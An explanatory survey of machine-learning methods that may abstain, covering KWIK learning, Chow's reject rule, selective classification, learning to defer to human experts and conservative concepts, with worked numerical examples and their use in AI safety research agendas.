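# Learners that abstain: KWIK learning, selective prediction and what their guarantees cover

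## Learners that may answer "I don't know"

An abstaining learner is a machine-learning algorithm that may return "I don't know" where an ordinary algorithm must return a prediction. Theorists write this extra output as ⊥ and call its use an abstention. Since the 1950s, they have studied much the same central question, which is how often an algorithm must abstain for its remaining answers to be right, or nearly always right. The answer depends largely on which rules the algorithm considers possible and on where its inputs come from.

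Suppose engineers train a classifier to separate pictures of cats from all other pictures, using a training set that contains only house cats and dogs. A user then submits a picture of a wild cat. People know that wild cats are cats, but a rule that groups them with house cats and a rule that groups them with dogs both fit the training set perfectly. An ordinary classifier will still return one label or the other. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this case to argue that a classifier in a safety-critical setting should flag the picture as ambiguous so that a person can label it.

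### Eight pictures and four rules

MIRI's talk illustrates the idea with eight labelled points in the plane, four positive and four negative, and four boundaries that each separate the positives from the negatives. A similar example with invented numbers allows calculation. Suppose each photograph is reduced to two measurements on a scale from 0 to 10, the animal's snout length s and its body size b. The pair (s, b) is the *input*, and "cat" or "not cat" is the *label*. The training set has house cats at (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 3), and dogs at (7, 7), (8, 6), (6, 8) and (9, 8). The learner considers four rules, which make up its *hypothesis class*. All four label the eight training pictures correctly, but they give conflicting labels to a lion, which is large with a short snout, and to a dachshund, which is small with a long one.

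| Rule | Condition for "cat" | Lion (2, 9) | Dachshund (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | s < 5 | cat | not cat |
| B | b < 5 | not cat | cat |
| C | s + b < 10 | not cat | cat |
| D | 2s + b < 15 | cat | cat |

The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that agree with every label seen so far. After eight labels, it still contains all four rules. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs that at least two rules in the version space label differently. It includes the lion and the dachshund. If a person now labels the lion "cat", only rules A and D remain, and they still disagree about the dachshund. Labeling the dachshund "not cat" then leaves only A, so the disagreement region is empty.

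This elimination leads to the right rule only if that rule was on the original list. Theorists call a problem *realizable* when the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class. If the true rule depended on something that none of the four rules uses, such as ear shape, all four could give the same wrong answer for a picture.

Two quantities describe how well an abstaining classifier performs. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g(x) is the probability that the system answers on input x at all. *Coverage* is the average of g over the inputs, Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)], i.e. the share of inputs that get an answer. *Selective risk* is the average loss on the answered inputs only:

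R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

Here ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so R is an error rate. Without the division by Φ, a system could lower its score simply by answering less often.

Suppose A is the true rule and 100 new pictures arrive: 90 house cats and dogs on which all the rules agree, six lions and four dachshunds, all at the positions given above. A system that applies rule B to everything has full coverage but gets all ten unusual animals wrong, a risk of 10%. A system that answers whenever at least three of the four rules agree abstains on the lions, where the rules split two against two, but gets the dachshunds wrong, because the three false rules agree with each other. Its coverage is 94% and its selective risk is 4/94, or about 4.3%. If the system answers only when the rules are unanimous, coverage falls to 90% and selective risk to zero. The selective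 risk would be zero for any other set of pictures too, as long as the true rule is in the version space, because a unanimous answer is then also the true rule's answer.

### An open label and a noisy label

A learner can also be unsure about a label because the labels themselves vary, even though no rule is in doubt. If half of all human labellers would call a blurred photograph a cat, the best possible description of it is "cat with probability one half". Averaging the four rules for the lion also gives one half, since two give "cat" and two give "not cat". A system that reports only this number cannot distinguish the two cases, but they call for different responses, because one label for the lion eliminates two of the four rules, while even a hundred labels for the photograph only confirm that the labellers disagree.

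*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which rule is right, which further data could remove. MIRI's talk equates it with ambiguity, where the learner has several plausible models and does not know which is correct. The label of any single picture may still be random, like the toss of a weighted coin. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives the example of a learner that must estimate a coin's probability of heads to within ε, with probability at most δ of being wrong. It abstains while it observes the first (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses, then reports the observed frequency of heads. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that takes 185 tosses. The learner then has no more reason to abstain, because it has learned the probability to the required accuracy, although the next toss of a fair coin is as unpredictable as the first. If the task is to predict the outcome itself, noise remains a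 good reason to abstain, however much data the learner has.

### Independent inputs and chosen inputs

Every guarantee for such learners also rests on an assumption about how inputs arrive. In the milder setting, inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the same in training and in use. In the harsher setting, an adversary chooses each input and may take into account everything the learner has done so far. The adversary stands for any process that generates inputs, with no assumptions about how it works. This includes processes in which the learner's own behaviour affects what it sees next. For example, a robot's choice of route determines which streets it observes.

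The standard model for independent draws is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). A PAC learner sees labelled examples and outputs a rule that, with probability at least 1 − δ, errs on at most a fraction ε of further inputs from the same distribution. It must do this for every distribution and in feasible time. A rule with an error rate above ε fits all of m independent examples with probability below e^(−εm). If there are K candidate rules, the chance that any such rule fits them all is below K·e^(−εm), and m = (1/ε)(ln K + ln(1/δ)) examples make that chance at most δ. For the four cat rules, with ε = 5% and δ = 1%, 120 examples are enough.

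For an infinite class, the usual measure of size is instead the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the number of inputs in the largest set that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split three points that form a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. The number of examples a PAC learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

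The PAC guarantee limits a learner's average error, so it permits errors on rare inputs. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, explain that nature may contain bizarre but very improbable examples, and that demanding that the learner classify them correctly would be unreasonable. If lions appear in one picture out of a thousand, a learner that settles on rule B and mislabels every lion may still meet the guarantee.

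Littlestone's *mistake-bound* model, from the late 1980s, covers inputs that an adversary chooses. It has no separate training phase. In each round the learner receives an input, predicts its label and then finds out the true one. The theory bounds the total number of wrong predictions, however long the run lasts. For a finite class, the learner can predict with the majority of the version space. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so a learner with K rules makes at most log₂ K mistakes, which is two for the cat rules. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the smallest number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee against the worst adversary, provided that the true rule is in the class and the learner may not abstain. Balsubramani (2015), in the survey *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, counts mistake bounds as strong results because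 they hold even against an adversary with full knowledge of the past and imply that the errors eventually stop. However, Li and colleagues point out that nothing limits when the last mistake may come.

### Thresholds on a line

The two dimensions can differ as much as possible, and one of the simplest classes shows why. Let the inputs be real numbers between 0 and 1, and let each rule have a threshold t, labeling inputs at or above t as 1 and inputs below t as 0. The VC dimension of this class is 1, because any single point can get either label, depending on the threshold, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger.

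Such a class is very easy to learn from independent draws. After m examples, the true threshold must lie in the gap between the largest input with label 0 and the smallest input with label 1. The learner can abstain inside the gap and answer everywhere else without ever being wrong. The next input falls into the gap only if it is the largest input with label 0 or the smallest with label 1 among all m + 1 inputs. At most two inputs fit that description, and because the draws are independent, each of the m + 1 inputs is equally likely to have come last. The chance of an abstention is therefore at most 2/(m + 1), which is 1% after 199 examples.

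None of this holds against an adversary that presents the midpoint of the gap, waits for the prediction and reveals the opposite label. Some threshold still fits all the labels, as the rules require, and the gap is now half as wide. On the real line this halving can continue forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Abstaining inside the gap doesn't help, because the adversary can place every input there. Limiting the precision of the threshold does help. With 1,024 possible thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is 10, while the VC dimension is still 1. More generally, Li and colleagues note that one can turn any mistake-bound algorithm into a PAC algorithm for the same class, but not always the reverse.

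### Where the subject comes from

The earliest work dealt with noise. Chow studied rejection in 1957, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived an optimal rejection rule and related the error rate to the rejection rate. As El-Yaniv and Wiener note, these solutions assume the underlying distributions are fully known, so the right rule is not in doubt and all rejection comes from overlap between the categories. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, introduced the set of rules consistent with the data, in a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. Rivest and Sloan used this set to build a "reliable" learner, which answers yes, no or "I don't know" and is never wrong when it answers yes or no. A program that always abstains also meets that condition, so they required that abstentions be rare. In 2008, Li and colleagues extended the ban on wrong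 answers to inputs chosen by an adversary and called their framework KWIK ("knows what it knows"). *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes KWIK as the first formal framework for abstention in that setting. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener returned to independently drawn inputs, under the name selective classification. They assumed no noise, so their learner abstains only when the data leave the label undetermined.

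### Why AI safety researchers took it up

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), sets out eight research problems for MIRI. The first, *inductive ambiguity identification*, is to train a system that detects when its training data leave the classification of a new case badly underdetermined, and that asks its user about such cases and no others. The name comes from a 2014 MIRI agenda. Another of the eight problems, conservative concepts, concerns classifiers that leave atypical edge cases out of a category. The paper illustrates inductive ambiguity with an old parable about a neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well, and the researchers found that every Soviet tank in the training set stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, so the network had learned to measure brightness.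 The story may not be true, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his own laboratory. His colleagues had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier identified the bugs very accurately from the size of the air bubbles in the slides. A system that solved the tank problem would detect that it had no example of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and would ask its user how to classify one.

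Taylor and colleagues also described the kind of guarantee they wanted for this problem and the other seven: "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They granted that this would seem extreme for most uses of machine learning, but argued that in a safety-critical system one small mistake can be catastrophic. Neither standard model provides this guarantee. A PAC learner may keep erring at rate ε indefinitely, and a mistake-bound learner may make its last mistake at the moment when a mistake does the most damage. A learner that can abstain could avoid both problems by asking a question wherever it might otherwise make a mistake, and Taylor and colleagues cite KWIK as a precedent.

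Most active-learning methods, in which the learner chooses which examples a person labels, assumed either a very simple hypothesis class or test inputs from a distribution that the learner could already sample during training. Taylor and colleagues considered both assumptions far too strong for general use, so they did not think the existing theory was ready for the job. The second assumption fails if the Soviets start to disguise their tanks once the system is in operation, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter, because the inputs then depend on the learner.

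The worry about underdetermined behaviour has outlasted that agenda. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), begins its discussion of generalisation by observing that a training set fixes behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and that infinitely many functions match the data there but differ elsewhere. The agenda also lists questions on which UK AISI knows of no earlier work. One is whether a method for supervising AI systems could abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee a limit on regret, which is how far the results fall short of the best achievable.

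## Deciding what an abstention costs and who takes the case

Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that eventually makes no significant mistakes. A designer who accepts a weaker guarantee can get many more answers from the system. The right guarantee depends on how much harm an error does compared with an abstention, and on who handles the cases the system declines.

### Four promises

Chow's formulation assigns a cost of 1 to each error and a fixed cost c to each abstention, and the system should minimize the expected total. This suits applications where someone can express both costs in the same unit. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) describes a doctor who can spend time and money on further laboratory tests instead of making a diagnosis, and a voice assistant that can lengthen the conversation by asking the user to rephrase a question.

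Sometimes nobody can say how bad an abstention is compared with an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the two may be measured in different physical units. The designer can then cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, which would suit a laboratory that has to keep the error rate of its reported results below a stated limit. Alternatively, the designer can cap the abstention rate and minimize the risk. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) connects this version with situations where the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the declined inputs. One example is a team of content moderators who can read only so many posts a day.

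The strictest guarantee is that every answer the learner gives is correct. KWIK learners meet it, up to a set tolerance, even against an adversary. This guarantee suits systems in which a single error could be catastrophic.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an error has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of c, and the most probable label for some input has probability p. Answering with that label has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently when p ≥ 1 − c, which is Chow's rule. With c = 0.1, an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, and the system should answer only when the best label is at least 90% likely. Examiners rely on the same arithmetic when they deduct marks for wrong answers but not for blanks. When the loss from abstaining varies between inputs, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule with c(x) in place of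 c.

If there are only two labels, a price of 1/2 or more removes any reason to abstain, because a guess is wrong at most half the time. For smaller prices, take 100 invented cases:

| Cases | Probability of the best label | Expected errors if answered |
|---|---|---|
| 70 clear | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| 20 doubtful | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| 10 hard | 0.60 | 4.0 |

Answering everything gives a total loss of 8.4, and abstaining on everything gives 10. A learner using Chow's rule with c = 0.1 answers the clear cases and abstains on the other 30, for a total loss of 4.4, with 1.4 from the answers and 3.0 from the abstentions.

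Franc and colleagues proved that a cap on risk and a cap on abstentions lead to the same kind of rule when the probabilities are known. The system ranks inputs by their chance of error, answers those below a threshold and may decide at random for those exactly at it. With a 5% cap on selective risk, it can answer both the clear and the doubtful cases, because 4.4 errors in 90 answers is 4.9%. The cap applies only to the average, so each doubtful case still has a 15% chance of error. With a cap of 20 abstentions, the system declines the hard cases and a random half of the doubtful ones, and its risk is 2.9/80, or 3.6%. If it had to promise no errors, it could not answer any of these cases, because it gets even the clear ones wrong 2% of the time.

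In all these calculations p is the true probability of the label given the input. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says these probabilities can't be known exactly in practice. Chow's rule tolerates some inaccuracy. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that, with c = 0.2, a system that knows the probability is above 0.8 gains nothing from learning whether it is above 0.88 or 0.96. But an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold can be arbitrarily bad. Three of the four cat rules above label the dachshund "cat", so a learner that treats their votes as probabilities estimates 0.75. At c = 0.3 the threshold is 0.7, and the learner answers "cat". If rule A is true, that answer is wrong for every dachshund. The 0.75 is only the fraction of the learner's rules that say "cat", so Chow's optimality proof gives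 no guarantee for it.

### A separate rule for abstaining

Chow's rule suggests training an ordinary classifier and abstaining wherever its confidence is low. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, showed that this can fail when the classifier comes from a limited family, and proposed learning two functions instead. A predictor h supplies the label, and a rejection function r makes the system abstain wherever r(x) ≤ 0. The cost of a case is then

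L(h, r, x, y) = 1[h is wrong and r(x) > 0] + c · 1[r(x) ≤ 0]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A one-dimensional example, similar to theirs but with invented numbers, shows the problem. A sensor gives readings spread evenly from 0 to 10. Below 2 the sensor is faulty and the label is a coin toss. From 2 to 5 the label is always negative, and above 5 it is always positive. The best predictor with a single boundary puts it at 5. Its confidence is the distance from 5, so it is more confident at a faulty reading of 1 than at a good reading of 6. If an abstention costs c = 0.1, no confidence threshold for this predictor brings the average cost below 0.10, the cost of answering everything. Moving the boundary to 2.5 and declining every reading up to 5 lowers the cost to 0.05, but this declines all the reliable negatives too. The separate function r(x) = x − 2 declines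 only the faulty readings and costs 0.02.

Cortes and colleagues also bounded the average loss on new cases from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds the average loss on m training cases by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) plus a term for each of the two families, which depends on how well that family can fit random labels. For 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.04. Like a PAC guarantee, the bound applies only to an average.

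The pair is hard to train directly on its cost because the cost is a count. A small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. Engineers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a substitute with a useful slope, and hope that this also makes the real cost low. A surrogate is *Bayes-consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the real cost. For one two-label surrogate from Cortes and colleagues, the excess of the real cost over its minimum is at most 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)) times the excess of the surrogate over its own minimum, a factor of about 1.4 at c = 0.1.

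### Passing the case to someone else

With a fixed penalty, every abstention adds the same amount to the total loss. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a decision-maker usually has to settle each declined case eventually, and is more accurate on some than on others. They called their alternative *learning to defer*. A *deferral* is an abstention that passes the case to a specific person or system, whose errors count towards the total loss. Abstention with a fixed penalty is the special case in which that person or system has the same expected loss on every input.

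Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule for minimising a system's errors. The rule defers when the probability of the model's best label is no higher than the probability that the expert is right on the same input. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanoma that lacks pigment, which a model may detect poorly and a doctor even more poorly. If the model is right on 70% of such cases and the doctor on 60%, Chow's rule with c = 0.1 abstains, and the doctor then gets 40% of them wrong instead of the model's 30%. Mozannar and Sontag's rule keeps these cases with the model because it compares the two accuracies.

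The comparison can also favour deferral when the model is confident. If the model is right on 92% of ordinary moles and the doctor on 97%, deferring reduces errors from 8% to 3%, even though the model's accuracy exceeds Chow's threshold of 90%. Accounting for the doctor's time may reverse this decision. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) sets the cost of an expert at the expected error plus a fee. With a fee of 0.1, deferring a mole costs 0.13 and answering costs 0.08, so the model should answer.

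Mozannar and Sontag's training method needs only a record of the expert's decisions on the training cases. They add one output, "defer", to an ordinary neural network. The loss rewards a high score on the true label and, whenever the expert was right, a high score on "defer" as well. When the loss is minimized, each label's score is its true probability divided by 1 + q, where q is the expert's chance of being right, and the score for "defer" is q/(1 + q). If the two labels for the unpigmented melanoma have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the doctor's chance of being right is 0.6, the scores are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38. The first label has the highest score, so the network answers.

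Training the classifier and the deferral rule together matters most when the model is simple. Mozannar and Sontag give an artificial example with two groups of cases, an expert who is perfect on the larger group, and a classifier that can draw only one straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, its line is a compromise between the groups and may fit neither. Joint training can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the line well to the smaller one.

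### When training finds the wrong division of labour

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss is Bayes-consistent, but in 2023 Mozannar, Lang and colleagues showed that this loss and others like it can miss a good linear solution. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) summarises their finding that this can happen even when some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together make no errors. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which concerned the minimum over all functions, not just linear ones. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) adds that Bayes-consistency gives no guarantee when the surrogate loss is only nearly minimised, because convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

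Two stronger properties address these gaps, and both are defined relative to H, the family of functions that training searches. A surrogate is *realizable H-consistent* if, whenever some member of H has zero real cost, every minimiser of the surrogate within H also has zero real cost. An *H-consistency bound* limits the excess real cost to some function Γ of the excess surrogate loss, for every member of H and every distribution. Both sides of the bound also include a correction, the minimizability gap, because there may be no single member of H that is best at every input. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses Γ(t) = √(2t) for an exponential loss. If the gaps are zero, an ordinary classifier whose surrogate loss is within 0.005 of the minimum is then guaranteed an error rate within 0.1 of the best, which is fairly loose.

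Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, proved bounds of this kind for abstention with a separate rejection function and more than two labels. Ni and colleagues had asked in 2019 whether even a Bayes-consistent surrogate existed for this setting. The 2023 paper also identifies a drawback of treating abstention as an extra label. In its example, one straight line separates the two labels and another cuts off a region of pure noise. A linear predictor with a linear rejection function solves the task exactly, but a system that gives "abstain" its own linear score cannot. In experiments on three image datasets, training the predictor first and the rejection function afterwards consistently beat the best extra-label losses.

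*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) identified surrogates with all three properties for deferral to one expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) extended the result to several experts. Its theorem for joint training requires H to contain every constant multiple of each of its functions, which holds for linear functions and many neural networks. With two or more experts, the theorem's conditions exclude the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for training classifiers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) instead estimates the label probabilities and each expert's accuracy separately, so the excess surrogate loss equals the sum of the estimation errors.

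These theorems make it more credible that training finds a good division of labour for the cases it has sampled. They guarantee nothing if the mix of cases or the expert changes afterwards.

### Experts who err, tire or fall behind

Madras and colleagues tested deferral with three simulated decision-makers: an accurate one who ignored fairness between groups, a strongly biased one, and one who was less accurate than the model overall because of poor accuracy on some subgroups. They report that learning to defer improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system even with biased or inconsistent decision-makers. The data were partly synthetic because real records of such decisions are hard to obtain, so the experiments show that the method can adapt to flaws of a known kind, whereas a hospital would first have to discover its doctors' flaws.

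Most later work also learns the deferral rule once, from stored data. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) reports that this is still largely true even of papers that include workload limits. Yet workload can change which cases are worth deferring. Suppose a doctor has time for only one of two cases. On the first, the model is right with probability 0.60 and the doctor with probability 0.65. On the second, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.98. Deferring the second is better, even though the model is less sure about the first, because it raises the chance of a correct answer by 18 percentage points rather than 5.

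An expert's accuracy may also fall as the day goes on. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models the expert's performance as a function of the number of cases already handled, and uses that number to decide each deferral while keeping the workload within lower and upper limits. If a doctor's accuracy starts at 95% and falls to 80%, cases on which the model is 88% accurate should go to the doctor at first and to the model later.

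In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), deferred cases join a queue, so each new deferral carries a larger penalty when the expert is busy. The queue also delays learning, because the system sees the true label only for deferred cases, and only after the expert has handled them. In the 2017 work on online abstention, the system instead sees the true label only when it answers. A learner that abstains for lack of data can therefore improve by deferring in the first setting, but in the second it has to risk an answer to learn anything about the case.

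## Abstaining from a fixed training set when consistent rules disagree

Many systems receive all their labels before they go into use and learn nothing from the cases they later decline. El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed a learner for this setting that meets the strictest guarantee above, under which every answer is correct. The learner uses what they call the *consistent selective strategy* (CSS), answering a new input only if every rule in the version space assigns that input the same label and abstaining otherwise.

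As with the cat rules, a unanimous answer is always right in the realizable case, because the true rule is one of those that agree. This proof doesn't depend on where the inputs come from, so their distribution affects only coverage. An adversary who picks the inputs can make the learner abstain more often but can't make it answer wrongly.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other learner with this guarantee can answer more often. Suppose a learner answers "cat" for the lion even though some rule that fits the training set labels it "not cat". That rule could be the true one, and if it were, the learner would see the same training set, answer "cat" and be wrong. The proof applies only to learners that must be right with certainty. As Balsubramani notes, a learner that has zero error only with high probability might abstain less.

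A more common heuristic is to abstain on inputs close to the classifier's boundary. Some of those inputs may lie outside the disagreement region, where abstaining gains nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that they improved this heuristic for linear classifiers by abstaining only inside the disagreement region.

### Testing an input with two fits

A version space can be infinite, so the learner can't always compare its members one by one. Instead, it can train twice for each new input, once with the input added to the training set as a positive example and once with it added as a negative. If each enlarged set has a rule that fits it perfectly, two consistent rules disagree about the input, and the learner abstains. If only one enlarged set has such a rule, every rule in the version space gives the input the label used in that set, and the learner answers with it. If neither does, no rule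 in the class fits the original training set, so the problem is not realizable.

Of the four cat rules, A and D still fit if the lion is added as "cat", and B and C still fit if it is added as "not cat", so the learner abstains. If a new house cat at (2, 2.5) is added as "not cat", no rule fits, so the learner answers "cat".

For linear classifiers, each fit checks whether a line, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, separates the positives from the negatives. Fast algorithms exist for this. But if the training algorithm misses a consistent rule, the learner may answer where it should have abstained. A neural network large enough to memorise arbitrary labels can fit almost any new input with either label, so the learner would abstain almost everywhere.

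### Two classes of VC dimension 1

With thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, the learner abstains only in the gap around the true threshold, which a new input hits with probability at most 2/(n + 1) after n examples. If the inputs are uniform and the true threshold is t, the exact probability is

(2 − tⁿ⁺¹ − (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1)

With 99 examples, this is about 2% unless t is very close to 0 or 1.

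In the class of *singletons*, each rule labels exactly one point of the interval positive and all others negative. This class also has VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either label but no rule labels two points positive. Suppose the learner has seen 99 examples, all negative. For any unseen point x, the rule whose one positive point is x still fits, and so do infinitely many rules that label x negative, so the learner must abstain on x. Under a continuous distribution, the 99 points it has seen have zero probability of coming up again, so its coverage is zero and would still be zero after a million negative examples.

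Singletons are at least as easy to learn as thresholds for an ordinary learner, because it can answer "negative" every time and be wrong with probability zero. VC dimension determines how many examples that learner needs, but not the coverage of a learner that must be certain.

The two classes differ in how many training examples constrain the version space. El-Yaniv and Wiener define the *version space compression set* as the smallest subset of the training examples that leaves the same version space as the full set. For thresholds, it has at most two members, the examples at the ends of the gap. For singletons with only negatives, each distinct example rules out a rule that no other example does, so the compression set contains every distinct example. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved a coverage bound that depends on the size of this set and on the complexity of the regions where all rules in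 a version space built from that many examples agree. The bound guarantees high coverage when both are small compared with the number of training examples.

### How much coverage the learner can guarantee

For a class of K rules and m independent examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is at least

1 − (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

If there are fewer possible inputs than rules, the number of inputs replaces K. The proof uses the fact that the version space is one of the 2ᴷ subsets of the class. If the rules in a subset all agree on at most a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, that subset can be the version space only if every training input falls where its rules agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, or less than e^(−εm). The probability that the version space is one of these subsets is therefore at most 2ᴷe^(−εm), and setting this equal to δ gives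 the bound.

The PAC bound contains ln K where the CSS bound contains K ln 2, because the PAC bound counts single rules instead of subsets. For 1,000 rules and δ = 1%, the PAC bound requires 231 examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, while the CSS bound requires 13,956 to guarantee 95% coverage.

This is a worst case, and many classes need far fewer examples. For 1,024 thresholds, the bound requires over 14,000 examples, but 39 are enough to bring the average abstention rate down to 5%. Still, no bound that depends only on K can be much better. El-Yaniv and Wiener used singletons to show that, with 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, there is a distribution for which the learner has at least a 10% chance of abstaining on at least 12% of inputs.

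They proved that no general guarantee is possible for infinite classes. Their example uses straight lines in the plane, a class with VC dimension 3. The inputs lie on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, with the positives on one arc and the negatives on the other. For any point on the positive arc that isn't in the training set, the tangent at that point, shifted slightly into the circle, puts the point on the negatives' side and leaves all the positive training examples on the other. A line between the arcs labels the same point positive. Both lines fit the training set, so the learner abstains on this point, and likewise on every other unseen point. Coverage is zero for any finite number of examples, even though a line between the arcs makes no errors. Balsubramani reads this as a sign that straight lines are an unnatural choice for data that lie on curves.

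Less awkward data allow a positive result. If the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions in d dimensions and a linear rule labels them, the abstention rate is at most of the order of

(ln m)^(d²) / (m · δ^((d+3)/2))

Only the corner points of the cloud of positives and of the cloud of negatives constrain the version space, and a Gaussian cloud has few corners. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the resulting bound on abstentions powerful, and it does show that abstentions become rare with enough examples, but it is weak at realistic sample sizes. Even if we ignore the constant and the δ term, the bound for a million examples is an abstention rate of about 4% in two dimensions, and it guarantees nothing in three. Actual coverage may be much higher than the bound guarantees.

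If coverage is too low, a designer can let the learner answer a random fraction α of the inputs in the disagreement region, using any rule from the version space. Setting α = 0 gives CSS, and α = 1 gives an ordinary classifier. In the earlier example with 90 common and ten unusual animals, a learner that uses rule B with α = 1/2 answers 95 pictures on average and gets about five of them wrong, a risk of about 5.3%.

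### Answering questions about geography

In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) applied the same principle to semantic parsing, which here means translating a question into a database query. Their model assumes that each word always contributes the same terms to the query, and that the query is the sum of these terms. If the training set pairs "cities in Iowa" with {city, IA}, "cities in Ohio" with {city, OH} and "area of Iowa" with {area, IA}, no example shows which word produces which term. But the learner can subtract "cities in Iowa" from "cities in Ohio" and add "area of Iowa" to get "area of Ohio", and the same steps on the terms give {area, OH}. Because terms add up in this way, every mapping consistent with the training set gives {area, OH} for the new question, even where the mappings disagree about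 individual words.

The learner can check unanimity by comparing only two suitably chosen mappings. When the model allows fractional counts, the consistent mappings form a convex region. The learner takes one mapping from inside this region and draws a second at random from a small ball around it. If any two consistent mappings disagree about a question, the mappings that agree with the first one form a slice with fewer dimensions than the region, like a line through a square, so the second mapping has probability zero of landing on it. Allowing fractional counts enlarges the version space, so the learner abstains more often, but its answers remain correct.

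The approach also tolerates a limited number of wrong training labels. If an adversary has changed the training queries in at most k places, the learner keeps every mapping that fits them with that many changes or fewer, so the true mapping is always kept. In tests on artificial data, Khani and colleagues found that all answers stayed correct as k grew, but the learner answered a smaller share of questions. A system that used only the best-fitting mapping and abstained when its output was far from whole numbers did worse, making errors at every confidence threshold on the training sets least favourable to it.

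Khani and colleagues then trained on 600 questions about US geography and tested on 280 others. The system recovered the full query for 59% of the test questions and made no errors. The best ordinary parser had 91.1% precision and recall. The proof doesn't cover this result, because real questions violate the model's assumptions. For example, "largest" translates differently in "largest river" and "largest city", which they handled by using pairs of words. Without the proof, zero errors in about 165 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.8%, at 95% confidence. They suggest using such a system as a first filter in critical applications and passing the questions it abstains on to people.

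### Concepts that exclude doubtful cases

CSS treats positive and negative answers alike, but a wrong "yes" often does more harm than a wrong "no". A *conservative concept* labels an input positive only if every rule in the version space does, and labels everything else negative, including the disagreement region. In the realizable case the true rule is in the version space, so CSS makes no errors and a conservative concept makes only false negatives.

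Suppose a system has to recognise screwdrivers by length and weight, and each rule in its class is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Its training set contains four screwdrivers: 15 cm and 60 g, 20 cm and 90 g, 25 cm and 150 g, and 28 cm and 120 g. The smallest rectangle that contains them runs from 15 to 28 cm and from 60 to 150 g. Every consistent rectangle contains this one, so it is the conservative concept. The *closure algorithm* outputs this rectangle.

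Negative examples help a learner that can abstain, although they make no difference to the closure algorithm. Suppose the training set also has a 40 cm tool of 100 g that isn't a screwdriver. CSS would then return "no" for a new tool of 50 cm and 100 g, because any rectangle that contained it and the four screwdrivers would also contain the 40 cm tool. CSS would abstain on a new tool of 32 cm and 100 g, because some consistent rectangles contain it and others don't. The conservative concept returns "no" for both new tools.

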